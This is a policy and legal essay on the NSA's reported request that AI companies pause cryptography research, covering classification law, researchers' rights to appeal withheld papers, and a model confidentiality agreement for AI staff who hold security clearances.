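Chen's instruction came during months of private talks between AI companies and the government. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, traces the talks to the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told two federal bodies, the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

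The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026) writes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the agency wanted a small team to do any further work in close coordination with it.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement two days later that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, had reported them promptly, and had consulted the government on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They did not announce a pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

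Two unnamed sources then told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. The story, published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), dates Anthropic's pause to October and Google's to November. VandeHei also reported the request but was unsure whether every company had complied.

Some kind of pause seems likely. The joint statement neither confirms nor denies one, and Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to make decisions about such sensitive work. The scope is much less certain. On November 30, Anthropic revealed a theoretical weakness in post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Either any pause did not cover that research or Anthropic had already finished it.

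The NSA may want lasting rules. According to Geo News, it has shared proposals with the companies that include:

- security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work
- a first look for the NSA at significant findings
- limits on customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects them to fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway. Clearances would also be a problem for the companies' many foreign experts. One source said some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work because the government had classified it.

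The case for temporary secrecy is fairly strong. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the findings, and users need time to replace vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. A clearance requirement would be harder to justify, because it could continue long after the weaknesses stopped mattering.

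The legal basis for one is also unclear. Under Executive Order 13526, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. A mathematical discovery that a company funded itself would not normally qualify. DOE's power to classify private nuclear research does not extend to cryptography. Export controls and secrecy orders on patent applications can restrict some cryptographic work without classifying all of it.

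### What an author can appeal

A laboratory author can formally challenge a classification, and DOE has to answer her, though it may be slow. An AI company's researcher has no comparable right when her employer withholds a paper, though she can ask her manager to reconsider. If the paper describes a danger, she can report the danger to Compliance or a government body, but neither step gets the paper published. AIWI found no appeal in OpenAI's policy for a whistleblower who disagrees with the outcome of a report.

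A researcher whose company withholds her paper at the NSA's request may be in the weakest position of all. If no official has classified the paper, she has no classification to challenge. She could argue that the government unconstitutionally coerced her employer, but officials are allowed to try to persuade a company, and Altman's remarks suggest that OpenAI agreed with them. She may not know that the government was involved. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models through largely hidden scrutiny.

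Formal classification could give some researchers more rights. An employee with a clearance and authorized access could challenge it under the executive order. A foreign colleague who had lost access to the work could not use that procedure, even if he had made the discovery.

### Drafting for AI staff who hold clearances

Suppose an AI company tests its models for the government. Some of its engineers hold clearances and move between classified projects and ordinary company research. The first job for whoever drafts the company's agreement is to separate the kinds of information:

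| Information | What governs it | Who decides whether it is secret |
|---|---|---|
| A classified report on foreign cyberattacks | SF 312, and Form 4414 if it is compartmented | The agency that classified it |
| Nuclear weapons data used to test a model | SF 312 and the Atomic Energy Act | DOE |
| Controlled unclassified information from an agency | The government contract and the rules for that category | The agency, under those rules |
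| Unpublished models, code and research | The company's agreement | The company |
| A cryptographic weakness the company found with its own money | The company's agreement, unless the government lawfully classifies the finding | The company at first |
| An employee's opinion of the company | No secrecy agreement, if she reveals no protected information | Nobody |

The company should use the government's own SF 312 and Form 4414 without changing a word. It can write its own agreement, but as a federal contractor it may not restrict reports of fraud, waste or abuse to federal investigators. The agreement should also satisfy SEC Rule 21F-17 and, in California, SB 53. The core of it could read:

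> This agreement covers the Company's trade secrets and unpublished research. It does not govern classified information, which I must protect under federal law and my separate agreement with the United States. The Company's own labels do not make information classified. I may criticize the Company and discuss my pay and working conditions. I may report a suspected violation of law, or a danger to health, safety or national security, to any government body authorized to receive the report. I do not have to tell the Company or ask its permission, and I may keep any award. I will share classified information only by a secure route and with people who may lawfully receive it. If the Company withholds my research, it will give me its reasons in writing within 30 days. It will also tell me whether the government requested or ordered the withholding, unless the law forbids the Company from telling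 me. I may appeal to a senior researcher who took no part in the decision.

The second paragraph protects reports of dangers that don't involve breaking the law, a protection the signers of the 2024 "right to warn" letter wanted. The company should add the trade secret notice and repeat the paragraph in its severance agreements. No law requires the third paragraph, but it would fill the gap in appeals. Its 30-day limit matches the first deadline for DOE's Office of Classification.

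The drafter also has to keep the company's agreement from seeming to have the legal force of SF 312. An engineer who signs both on the same morning may think revealing a product plan could send her to prison. The company should have her sign them at separate meetings, and its agreement should not cite the espionage laws or copy SF 312's phrases about damage to the United States. The company should also avoid stamping its papers "Confidential", because that is the name of the lowest level of classified information. "Company Proprietary" would be clearer.

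Managers should not threaten an employee's clearance in a dispute over company secrets. Companies have to report certain security concerns about cleared staff to the government, which gives a manager an easy way to frighten a critic. The company's security officer should decide what to report, without involving the manager in the dispute.

The company should not treat its own approval of a paper as the government's. An engineer who has signed Form 4414 may need a government prepublication review as well as the company's permission. If her draft might contain classified information, the government should review it before the company's ordinary reviewers see it.

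Suppose one of these engineers finds a new weakness in a common cipher, and an NSA official calls the company to ask it to keep quiet about it. The company's agreement governs the finding, so the company can withhold her paper but has to tell her about the request. She should ask whether an official has begun a classification decision, because SF 312 covers some information that is still awaiting one. If none has, the call has not changed her duties under SF 312, and the company should not tell her otherwise.
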